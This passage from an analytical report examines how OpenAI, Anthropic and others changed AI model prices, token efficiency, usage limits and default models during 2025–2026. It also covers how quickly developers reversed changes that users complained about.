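Ordinary work may be starting to make up a larger share of AI spending. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the classified spending in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks companies may be using the models in customer service chatbots, and expects this work to favour fast, cheap models over Opus, Fable, Sol or Astra. Such a sudden rise could also come from a few large customers, or from the way Ramp assigns spending to departments, which it had only just begun to do. Cheap models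 also cost so little per token that support teams would have to use an enormous number of tokens to match what engineers spend.

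## Have developers responded to pressure on price?

Developers have cut prices, but the cuts came within a few months and were much deeper for light and mid-priced models than for flagships. In spring 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each launched a model at two or three times the price of an earlier one. Prices then fell. OpenAI's newest light model cost $1 per million input tokens in early July, and its successor cost ten cents by late September.

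### A year of price changes

Until the summer of 2026, developers rarely changed the price of a closed model that was still their latest. Lisk found that the prices of individual models on OpenRouter barely moved in the six months to February. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, notes that AI companies have long sold small "flash" versions of their large models and discounted older releases. Customers could also save by waiting for a new model. According to Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic launched that model in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, down from $15 and $75.

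The table lists the main changes since then.

| Date | Model | List price, input / output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 67% below the previous Opus |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | about double GPT-5.4 |
| May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 / $9 | triple Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | double Claude Opus 4.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | same as Opus 4.8 |
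| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | same as GPT-5.5 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% below its launch price |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 20% and 33% below its launch price |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 20% below Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 50% below GPT-5.6 Sol |
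| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 50% and 58% below GPT-5.6 Luna |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |

Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) calls that model's price rise the largest from a single release in the GPT-5 series. Google's increase is harder to reconcile with concern for ordinary users, because customers choose the Flash tier for its low price. The bill for the office with a thousand emails would have risen from 31 cents to 93. The new Flash was a better model. In the test results that accompany OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), it scored 50.2 on the Intelligence Index of the time, compared with 46.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from Google's higher tier. But an office gains little from a more capable email sorter. Willison thought the three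 big developers were testing how much their API customers would tolerate.

Anthropic's subscribers also faced a price increase. *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* reports that paid plans included Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, after which subscribers needed credits to use it.

OpenAI made the first big cut, which it announced on July 30 in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It lowered the price of Luna by 80% and the mid-priced Terra by 20%, but left the price of Sol, then the flagship, unchanged. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee, but Luna and Terra used fewer of their credits. Axios noted that this cut came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often come months after. OpenAI cut Sol's price on August 21. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes the new price as promotional and available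 until at least November 21.

Anthropic dropped a planned price increase the same month. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5* had described the model's price of $2 and $10 as an introductory offer ending on August 31. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Anthropic then made that price permanent.

In September OpenAI replaced Sol as its flagship with a much more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra. Less than three weeks later, it halved Sol's price. Customers who stayed with Sol saved half, but those who always bought OpenAI's best model paid two and a half times as much as in August. Anthropic kept Fable's list price at $10 and $50 when it released Fable 5.1, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of cached input.

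xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21 and promoted it on performance for the price. It cost $2 and $6, or twice that for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Within 24 hours, Mills wrote, newer releases had wiped out much of its price advantage. DeepSeek also brought out V4.1 Flash that month, at $0.15 and $0.60, with double rates at peak hours. DeepSeek said that it beat the company's previous flagship, so customers could get that level of ability for less. But it cost more than the $0.14 and $0.28 that V4 Flash had cost in May. GPT-6 Luna was cheaper than V4.1 Flash at any hour, which meant that a Chinese open-weight model was no longer automatically the cheaper choice.

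Some of these prices are temporary. Franzen lists Google's newer Flash models, 3.7 and 3.8, at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026 and at double those prices from January 1. OpenAI told him that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent.

The flagships followed in November, when Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% and OpenAI matched it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both still cost 60% more per input token than the companies' earlier flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

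### Lower prices or fewer tokens?

A model can also become cheaper to use because it needs fewer tokens for the same work. The two effects multiply:

cost ratio = price ratio × token ratio

A model that costs 20% less per token than another and uses 25% fewer tokens costs 40% less per task. Developers tend to announce only the combined saving, but readers can use their price lists to work out how much comes from lower prices and how much from lower token use. The Fable 5.1 figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis's tests, and the others come from the developers' announcements.

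| Comparison | Price ratio | Token ratio | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, on the Intelligence Index | 0.73 | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5, on Cursor's coding benchmark | 0.50 | about 1 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5, on AutomationBench | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's factuality test | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Fable 5.1's extra tokens added more to its cost than its cheaper cached input saved. Opus 5's saving came almost entirely from lower prices. GPT-6 Sol's saving seems to come more from using fewer tokens, but OpenAI chose a flattering comparison. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), it compared Sol at its second-highest effort setting with Opus 5 at its highest, where the last few points cost the most. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5, even at its lowest setting,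 passed more AutomationBench tasks than any other model. OpenAI's comparison was also out of date, since Opus 5.5 had come out earlier that day. If Opus 5.5 really costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, Sol's cost was about 15% of Opus 5.5's, compared with 9% of Opus 5's.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that 40% saving for typical work. The price of new input and output fell by 20%, and the price of cached input by 60%. A customer who uses no cached input would need 25% fewer tokens to save 40% (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If cached input made up half of the old bill, the price cuts alone would be enough (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Companies that run agents on long tasks can therefore count on most of the saving, but an office that sends short, unrelated requests gets it only if the model reduces token use on the office's work as much as it did in Anthropic's tests.

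The July cut in Luna's cost came entirely from its lower price. At launch, OpenAI put Luna's cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at about one-sixteenth of Fable 5's. Three weeks later, it said Luna cost nearly 99% less than Fable 5. The 80% price cut alone would reduce Luna's cost from one-sixteenth of Fable 5's to one-eightieth, a saving of 98.75%, with no change in the number of tokens used.

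A lower price can also come with a weaker model. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol and Luna improved on their predecessors, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reported that the only independent measurement published on launch day showed Sol to be no more capable than its predecessor and Luna slightly worse. For email sorting, half the price is probably worth a small loss of ability, but a company with a working application would have to check that it still works with the new model.

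### Why prices fell

In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its engineers and its own models for the price cut. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs its models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, the cost of a Luna token fell to 0.8 / 1.15, or about 70% of its earlier level, while the price fell to 20% of its earlier level. OpenAI also cited years of earlier improvements, but it must have known about most of them when it set Luna's original price three weeks before.

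OpenAI may still have made a profit on Luna after the cut. If Luna cost 15 cents per million input tokens to run at launch, OpenAI was charging nearly seven times its cost then, and about twice its cost after the efficiency gains and the price cut. Efficiency made the cut easier to afford, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up so much of its margin on Luna and none on Sol, which had presumably become cheaper to run as well.

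Cheaper computing hardware is an even less likely cause. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported that rents for Nvidia's H100 chips fell sharply in the spring but had risen 20% from their June low by mid-August, while token prices kept falling. H100 rents rose another 6.7% in November, and rents for the newer B200 rose 10.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). These rents are only a rough guide to the costs of large developers, which often own their chips or lease them for years.

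Customers were complaining about prices. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026), published on July 12, cited Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who wanted token prices to fall by as much as 90%. Luna's price had fallen that far by September 22. But companies complained mainly about the cost of agents and flagship models, and OpenAI first cut the price of its cheapest model, which contributed least to those bills. Anthropic's changes fit the complaints better. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents Opus 5 as a response to complaints about Fable, and cheaper cached input mostly helps customers who run agents.

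Competition from open-weight models explains the pattern of OpenAI's July cuts better than complaints do. OpenAI cut prices most in the light tier, where Chinese models were the closest substitutes, less in the middle and not at all at the top. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* compared Luna's new price with those of Google's Flash-Lite and Chinese start-ups' models. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Roytburg (2026), who reported the remark in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, also notes that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp used open-weight or Chinese models, which casts some doubt on the competition explanation. But OpenAI may have been less worried about the customers it had already lost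 than about the start-ups on platforms like OpenRouter, where V4.1 Flash took first place with a 172% jump in weekly use.

OpenAI and Anthropic also competed with each other. Between August 1 and early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Kharazian told Roytburg that developers were being forced to cut prices while customers also moved to cheaper models, and that OpenAI was winning a growing share of tokens on price. Anthropic could still charge more, but its advantage was shrinking. In late October, The Information reported that OpenAI's Codex had gained ground on Claude Code because it was cheaper. Anthropic cut Fable's price two weeks later, and *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) mentioned that report in its coverage of the cut. Of the four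 explanations, defending market share probably accounts for most of the cuts, with developers competing against Chinese rivals at the low end and against each other higher up.

### What the timing can show

The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Sol and Luna on September 22, 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. OpenAI may well have timed the release with Anthropic in mind, but it can't have developed the models in response to Opus 5.5's release, and it probably didn't set their prices in response either. Its announcement compared Sol with the older Opus 5, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it before knowing how Opus 5.5 performed.

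The slower sequence looks more like cause and effect. Businesses objected to their bills in the spring and early summer, Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic stalled at about 11%, and price cuts followed. In *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, Nusca (2026) read the August cut to Sol's price as a sign that OpenAI had noticed customers' reluctance to pay for the best model. But OpenAI launched Astra at two and a half times Sol's price less than two weeks after that cut, so it evidently thought some customers would still pay more.

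Rivals launch models so frequently that a price cut will often follow a launch by coincidence. If rivals made important releases at random, once every ten days on average, there would be about a 75% chance of at least one in the two weeks before any given date (1 − e^−1.4). Developers can also anticipate each other's cuts, and they hear the same complaints from the same customers, so two companies might lower their prices in the same week without either reacting to the other's cut. Records of when each company decided on its prices would be much better evidence than announcement dates.

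### More tokens for about the same money

The price cuts coincided with a large increase in use. According to EconoTimes, customers paid for 79% more tokens in November than in October while the average price fell by 39%, so total spending rose by only 8%. The figures are consistent with each other (1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09), but EconoTimes doesn't name their source, and it published the article on November 26, before the month ended.

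As with Vercel's monthly figures, the price elasticity depends on how much use would have grown anyway. If use would have stayed flat, the elasticity was about −1.2, and cheaper tokens raised total spending. If use would have grown by 20% without a change in price, the elasticity was about −0.8, and developers as a group would have earned more at October's prices. Cheaper tokens raised total spending only if underlying growth was below about 9%. Spending had grown by 40% in October, so underlying growth above 9% seems quite likely. Part of the fall in price came from customers' choice of models, since the article singles out the growing use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

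Flight was more optimistic in August. Average token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June, yet AI spending per employee rose in July by 49% among the top 1% of businesses on Ramp, 25% among the top 10% and 9% at the median. Flight took this as tentative evidence that cheaper AI increases total spending, and saw the recovery in chip rents as another sign of strong demand. But OpenAI didn't cut Luna's price until July 30, too late to affect July's bills. Fable 5 returned to the market on July 1, and GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 came out that month, so businesses had new models to try. In August, average prices kept falling and spending per employee among the top 1% fell too.

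A developer that cuts a price by 20% needs to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue, and one that cuts it by 80% needs to sell five times as many. Friar said that OpenAI's revenue from business customers grew by 32% from June to July, but that growth also came before the cut. OpenAI's later revenue would be a better test, particularly if the company reported revenue from new uses of AI separately from revenue taken from Anthropic.

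Anthropic's securities filing showed that its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Fortune reported that quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Lower prices can't account for much of the slowdown, because Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5 only eight days before the quarter ended. Slower growth may instead have led to lower prices in November, when Anthropic needed to speed up growth before its stock market listing. Forlini describes the launch of the lower-priced Fable 5.2 as critical to that effort.

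### How cheaper tokens lead to larger bills

Businesses' AI bills had tripled by July even though the price per token had collapsed, The Next Web reported, because agents use so many more tokens per task. Suppose an office asks Opus 5 to draft a reply to a complaint. The model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300, which costs 1.25 cents. Later the office switches to an agent running on Opus 5.5, which handles the whole complaint in 20 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the work and produces 300 tokens of output, and at every step the model rereads the entire record:

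1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 input tokens

Only 20,000 of these are new, and the rest qualify for the cached price. Excluding the charge for storing the cached text, the agent costs 8 cents for new input, 3.8 cents for cached input and 12 cents for output, or about 24 cents in all. The office now pays 19 times as much per complaint, even though every price has fallen. The price cuts did help, since the same agent would have cost about 35 cents on Opus 5.

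The agent might well be worth the money if it also finds the order and issues the refund, which would have taken a clerk several minutes. But managers who based their budgets on falling token prices would spend more than they expected. Very long tasks can cost even more than this calculation suggests, because OpenAI's September price list doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for long prompts.

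Friar told the same conference that she would love to "get us away from token-counting" and have business customers pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then bear the cost of failed attempts and unnecessary reasoning, which would give it a reason to reduce both. OpenAI and the customer would first have to agree on what counts as completed, which is easy for sorting an email but much harder for writing a legal memo.

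### What launch announcements put first

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, opens by calling the model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". It gives the price only after a coding benchmark, even though Anthropic had just cut the price by two-thirds. Further down, it measures efficiency in tokens rather than dollars. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the cheaper Sonnet 4.5's best score on a programming benchmark while using 76% fewer output tokens.

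By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were putting cost at the top of their launch announcements. OpenAI put "stronger performance per dollar" in the subtitle of its GPT-5.6 launch post. In the post's first benchmark result, OpenAI reported that Sol, at medium effort, beat Fable 5 by 11.4 points on Agents' Last Exam at roughly a quarter of the estimated cost. Anthropic said in the first paragraph of its Opus 5 announcement that the model had nearly the intelligence of Fable 5 at half the price. However, Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 only a month or so earlier, at double the Opus rate. In September, Anthropic summed up Opus 5.5 with one sentence about its performance and one cost saving, and OpenAI gave a cost per task with most of Sol's scores.

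Developers still promote their newest flagship models mainly on capability. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September with its 98% score on FrontierMath. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as "next generation of intelligence for the hardest knowledge work and coding problems", and its product page compares the model with others on 14 benchmarks without giving the cost of any result. The page also mentions the lower price, under availability. The press gave the price cut more prominence. For example, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, put the record scores and the 20% cut in the same headline.

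Part of the apparent change since 2025 comes from comparing different tiers. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's flagship, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were below Fable in its range, and a company has an obvious reason to promote its second-best model on value for money. GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence of a change, because OpenAI promoted its flagship on cost as well. Even when developers emphasise value for money, they usually measure that value with a demanding benchmark. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Luna for classifying customers' messages and analysing documents in bulk, but cited Agents' Last Exam as evidence of its value for money.

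## Have developers responded to complaints about usability?

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI changed the tone, relevance and conversational flow of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe these as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks", and the same is true of most of what makes a chatbot easy to use. Testers who use the API never run into a subscriber's weekly limit, and a model that takes five minutes to answer normally loses no points for it. A score also describes a model on the day of the test, so it doesn't change if the developer later shortens the model's reasoning in its app or withdraws the model.

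### The GPT-5 launch

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers chose from a menu of models with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. It was hard to tell from the names which models reasoned before answering. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the menu notoriously bad and noted that many people had stayed with the default, GPT-4o, which was by then a year old.

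On August 7 OpenAI replaced the menu with GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any request for more thought, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

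Many more people used reasoning models after the launch. Altman's figures, quoted by Willison (2025) on August 10, show that the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. On a typical day before the launch, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers didn't use the reasoning models they were paying for. But Altman released the figures within days of the launch, when many people were trying out the new system, and the figures don't show whether the extra reasoning gave anyone a better answer.

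The complaints began almost immediately, because OpenAI had withdrawn eight older models, including GPT-4o, without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose work depended on a particular model, and others who suspected the router of sending their questions to cheaper models. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, and a Reddit post crediting it with helping the writer through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes. The router also broke down for part of the first day, and Altman admitted in an update that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

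Willison quoted a user who wrote that "not all of us need a pro coding model". Critics make a similar complaint about rankings. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI had promised state-of-the-art performance in coding, maths, writing and health, yet some customers wanted the older model back because they liked how it wrote.

On August 8, about a day after GPT-5 launched, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, double their GPT-5 limits and show which model was answering. By August 12, all paying users could select GPT-4o again and could also choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, points to a commercial reason for the speed. Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get GPT-4o back.

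### What became of the router

Some users also found GPT-5's reasoning model too slow. On September 17, 41 days after the launch, OpenAI let paying users choose how long the model spent reasoning and made a shorter time the default.

On December 11 OpenAI stopped automatically switching models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this to "maximize choice", a weak explanation, since the change removed an option. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives more weight to users' impatience, but argues that OpenAI should have taught them why a slower answer can be better.

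The saving could have been large. Suppose that a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, and that the router sends 7% of messages to the reasoning model. (Altman's 7% was a share of users, so the true share of messages may have been quite different.) The average message then costs

0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.63

times as much as a fast answer, and removing the router cuts the bill by 39% if nobody selects Thinking by hand. Few free users probably did, since under 1% had used a reasoning model on a given day when they had to choose one themselves.

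Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro on September 14, 2026. These subscribers now choose between thinking levels such as Instant, Medium and High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The names are much clearer than o4-mini-high, but users again have to judge how hard their question is. In October OpenAI made the wait less of a problem by letting GPT-6 start answering while still thinking.

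Even a user who picks a level may not get the same amount of reasoning from one month to the next. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings, saying that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and did not restore it until February 4, so subscribers who had chosen that setting for more thorough answers got less reasoning in the meantime.

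### GPT-4o's second retirement

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal of GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If OpenAI counted all users and one in twenty paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did. The figure could also represent about 700,000 people, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users the previous August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on some who weren't willing to give it up. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT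 models* confirms that the model remained available through the API, so people with some technical skill could still use it if they paid by the token.

OpenAI has since made model retirements more predictable. In May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported, and let paying users keep the previous model for three months. In June it said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor's release. This is a clear improvement on August 2025, when OpenAI gave no notice, but free users still have to accept a new default when it arrives.

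### Claude Code's six bad weeks

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting of Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Users then complained about quality, and the company restored the high setting on April 7. It said they preferred to start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks. OpenAI, by contrast, said ChatGPT's users preferred faster answers. Both companies can be right about their own customers, since a programmer may lose an hour to a bad piece of code, while someone who wants a recipe may care more about getting it quickly.

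Anthropic made two further mistakes in the same period. LeadDev describes a bug, introduced on March 26, that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and used up subscribers' limits faster. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that capped the model's comments between actions at 25 words. This made the model's code measurably worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

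InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so their reports didn't seem to describe the same problem. After the last fix, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. None of the changes affected the API, so anyone rerunning a benchmark on Claude through it during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, even though paying customers were getting worse work.

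### Usage limits

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI told some subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan that they would get a smaller allowance for Codex and for Work, its agent for longer office tasks, at the same price. On October 29 it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of subscribers who were already on the lower limit. OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes. Competition with Anthropic for programmers may have mattered as much as complaints did.

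Free users gained more in August, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model and announced unlimited text chats, though limits on images, file uploads and other tools remained. OpenAI could afford this because Luna is cheap. Someone who sends 20 messages a day, each involving 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would use 300,000 input tokens and 180,000 output tokens a month. At Luna's list price at the time, that would cost about 28 cents, and OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower. OpenAI had also begun showing advertisements to some free users in February, so longer conversations could bring in revenue.

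Someone who drafts letters and looks things up probably benefits more from never reaching a limit than from occasional access to a stronger model. This is the clearest case of a developer using a cheap model to give ordinary users something they wanted, and it also suited the developer.

### How billing shapes the default

A developer's short-run profit from a customer depends on how the customer pays. If the customer uses *q* tokens, each of which costs the developer *c* to produce, then

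profit from a flat fee = fee − q × c

profit from token billing = q × (price − c)

Each extra token reduces a developer's profit from a subscriber but increases it from a customer who pays by the token, so one would expect developers to choose defaults that use few tokens for subscribers and many for customers who pay by the token. Over time, though, both kinds of customer can leave if the default serves them badly.

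Two of ChatGPT's defaults for free users, GPT-5.2 Instant and Luna, fit this prediction well. The defaults for paying users fit it less well, since in October 2026 those users got GPT-6 Sol, which is much more expensive than Luna. Even for free users, the original router seems to have raised OpenAI's costs, because it sent many more of them to a reasoning model.

Anthropic gave some Claude Code subscribers a better default too. claudefa.st's *Claude Code Model Selection* reports that the cheaper Pro and Team plans now default to Opus instead of Sonnet 5. A developer can still limit the cost of a better default by capping usage. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, it switched some subscribers on the more expensive Max plan from Opus to Sonnet after a set amount of use.

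Product Impact Pod's *OpenAI & Anthropic are charging us way more than we need* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that developers steer customers to expensive models. It claims that every major consumer AI product uses its most expensive model as the default. That was false for ChatGPT's free users, and by October it was also false for its paying users, since Astra cost five times as much as Sol. A consultant who advises companies on AI spending wrote the article, and its calculations use a price for Opus three times what Anthropic was charging.

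Claude Code offers better evidence for a narrower version of the charge. According to *Claude Code Models*, a guide from June 2026, the default model for Enterprise customers who paid by the token was Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For Enterprise customers with subscription seats, it was Sonnet 4.6, at $3 and $15. The customers billed by the token got a default that cost two-thirds more per token. Yet Anthropic says on a help page that Sonnet is the right choice for "the large majority of coding work", and that customers who pay by the token have no hard stop on their spending.

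Anthropic may have had a more innocent reason for giving customers who pay by the token an expensive default. These customers have no allowance to run out of, so the default can't lock them out. Subscribers to Max and Team Premium also started on Opus, despite paying a flat fee, so Anthropic may have been matching the default to how much customers paid as well as how they paid. The billing method seems to have influenced the default, but Anthropic didn't make the more expensive Fable, which would have produced the largest bills, the default on any plan.

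This kind of steering can happen only in products that choose a model for the customer. A company that uses the API to sort its email normally has to name the model in each request. So if it pays for a flagship model it doesn't need, the cause is more likely advertising, habit or a lack of testing than a default setting.

### Who paid for the fixes

A faster default pleases impatient users but also saves the developer money, so it is weak evidence that the developer puts users first. The table separates fixes that save the developer money from those that probably raised its costs. Days are counted from the change or launch that caused the problem.

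| Problem | Response | Days | Likely effect on the developer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o | Promised to restore it for Plus subscribers | 1 | Higher |
| GPT-5's reasoning model was slow | Added a choice of thinking times, with a shorter default | 41 | Lower |
| ChatGPT's Extended setting did less thinking | Restored the earlier thinking time | 25 | Higher |
| Claude Code got worse at medium effort | Restored high effort as the default | 34 | Higher |
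| OpenAI planned to cut an allowance on its $200 plan | Cancelled the cut | 30 | Higher |

Four of the five responses probably cost the developer money, but all four reversed something the developer had done, leaving customers roughly where they had started. Most took about a month. Doubling the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers and moving cheaper Claude Code plans to Opus are better examples of developers giving customers more at their own expense.

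An expensive reversal can be worthwhile if it stops enough subscribers from cancelling. If keeping GPT-4o running cost OpenAI $1 million a month, and each Plus subscriber paid $20 and cost $10 to serve, the company would break even by preventing 100,000 cancellations. Losing a free user in August 2025, by contrast, would have saved OpenAI money. Advertising has started to change that, because OpenAI now earns some revenue from free users.
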